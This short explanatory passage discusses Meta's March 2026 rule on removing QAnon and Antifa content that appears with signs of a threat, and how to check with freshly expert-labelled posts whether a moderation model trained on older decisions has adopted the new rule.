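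In March 2026 Meta also announced that it would remove content about QAnon, a conspiracy movement, and Antifa, a loose anti-fascist movement, when it appears together with signs of a threat. Even a good model may keep applying the old rule if it was trained on decisions from before the change. To check whether the model had adopted the new rule, Meta would need experts to label a fresh set of posts about these movements under the new wording, including some with no sign of a threat. It should also decide beforehand how many mistakes would lead it to return those decisions to people.
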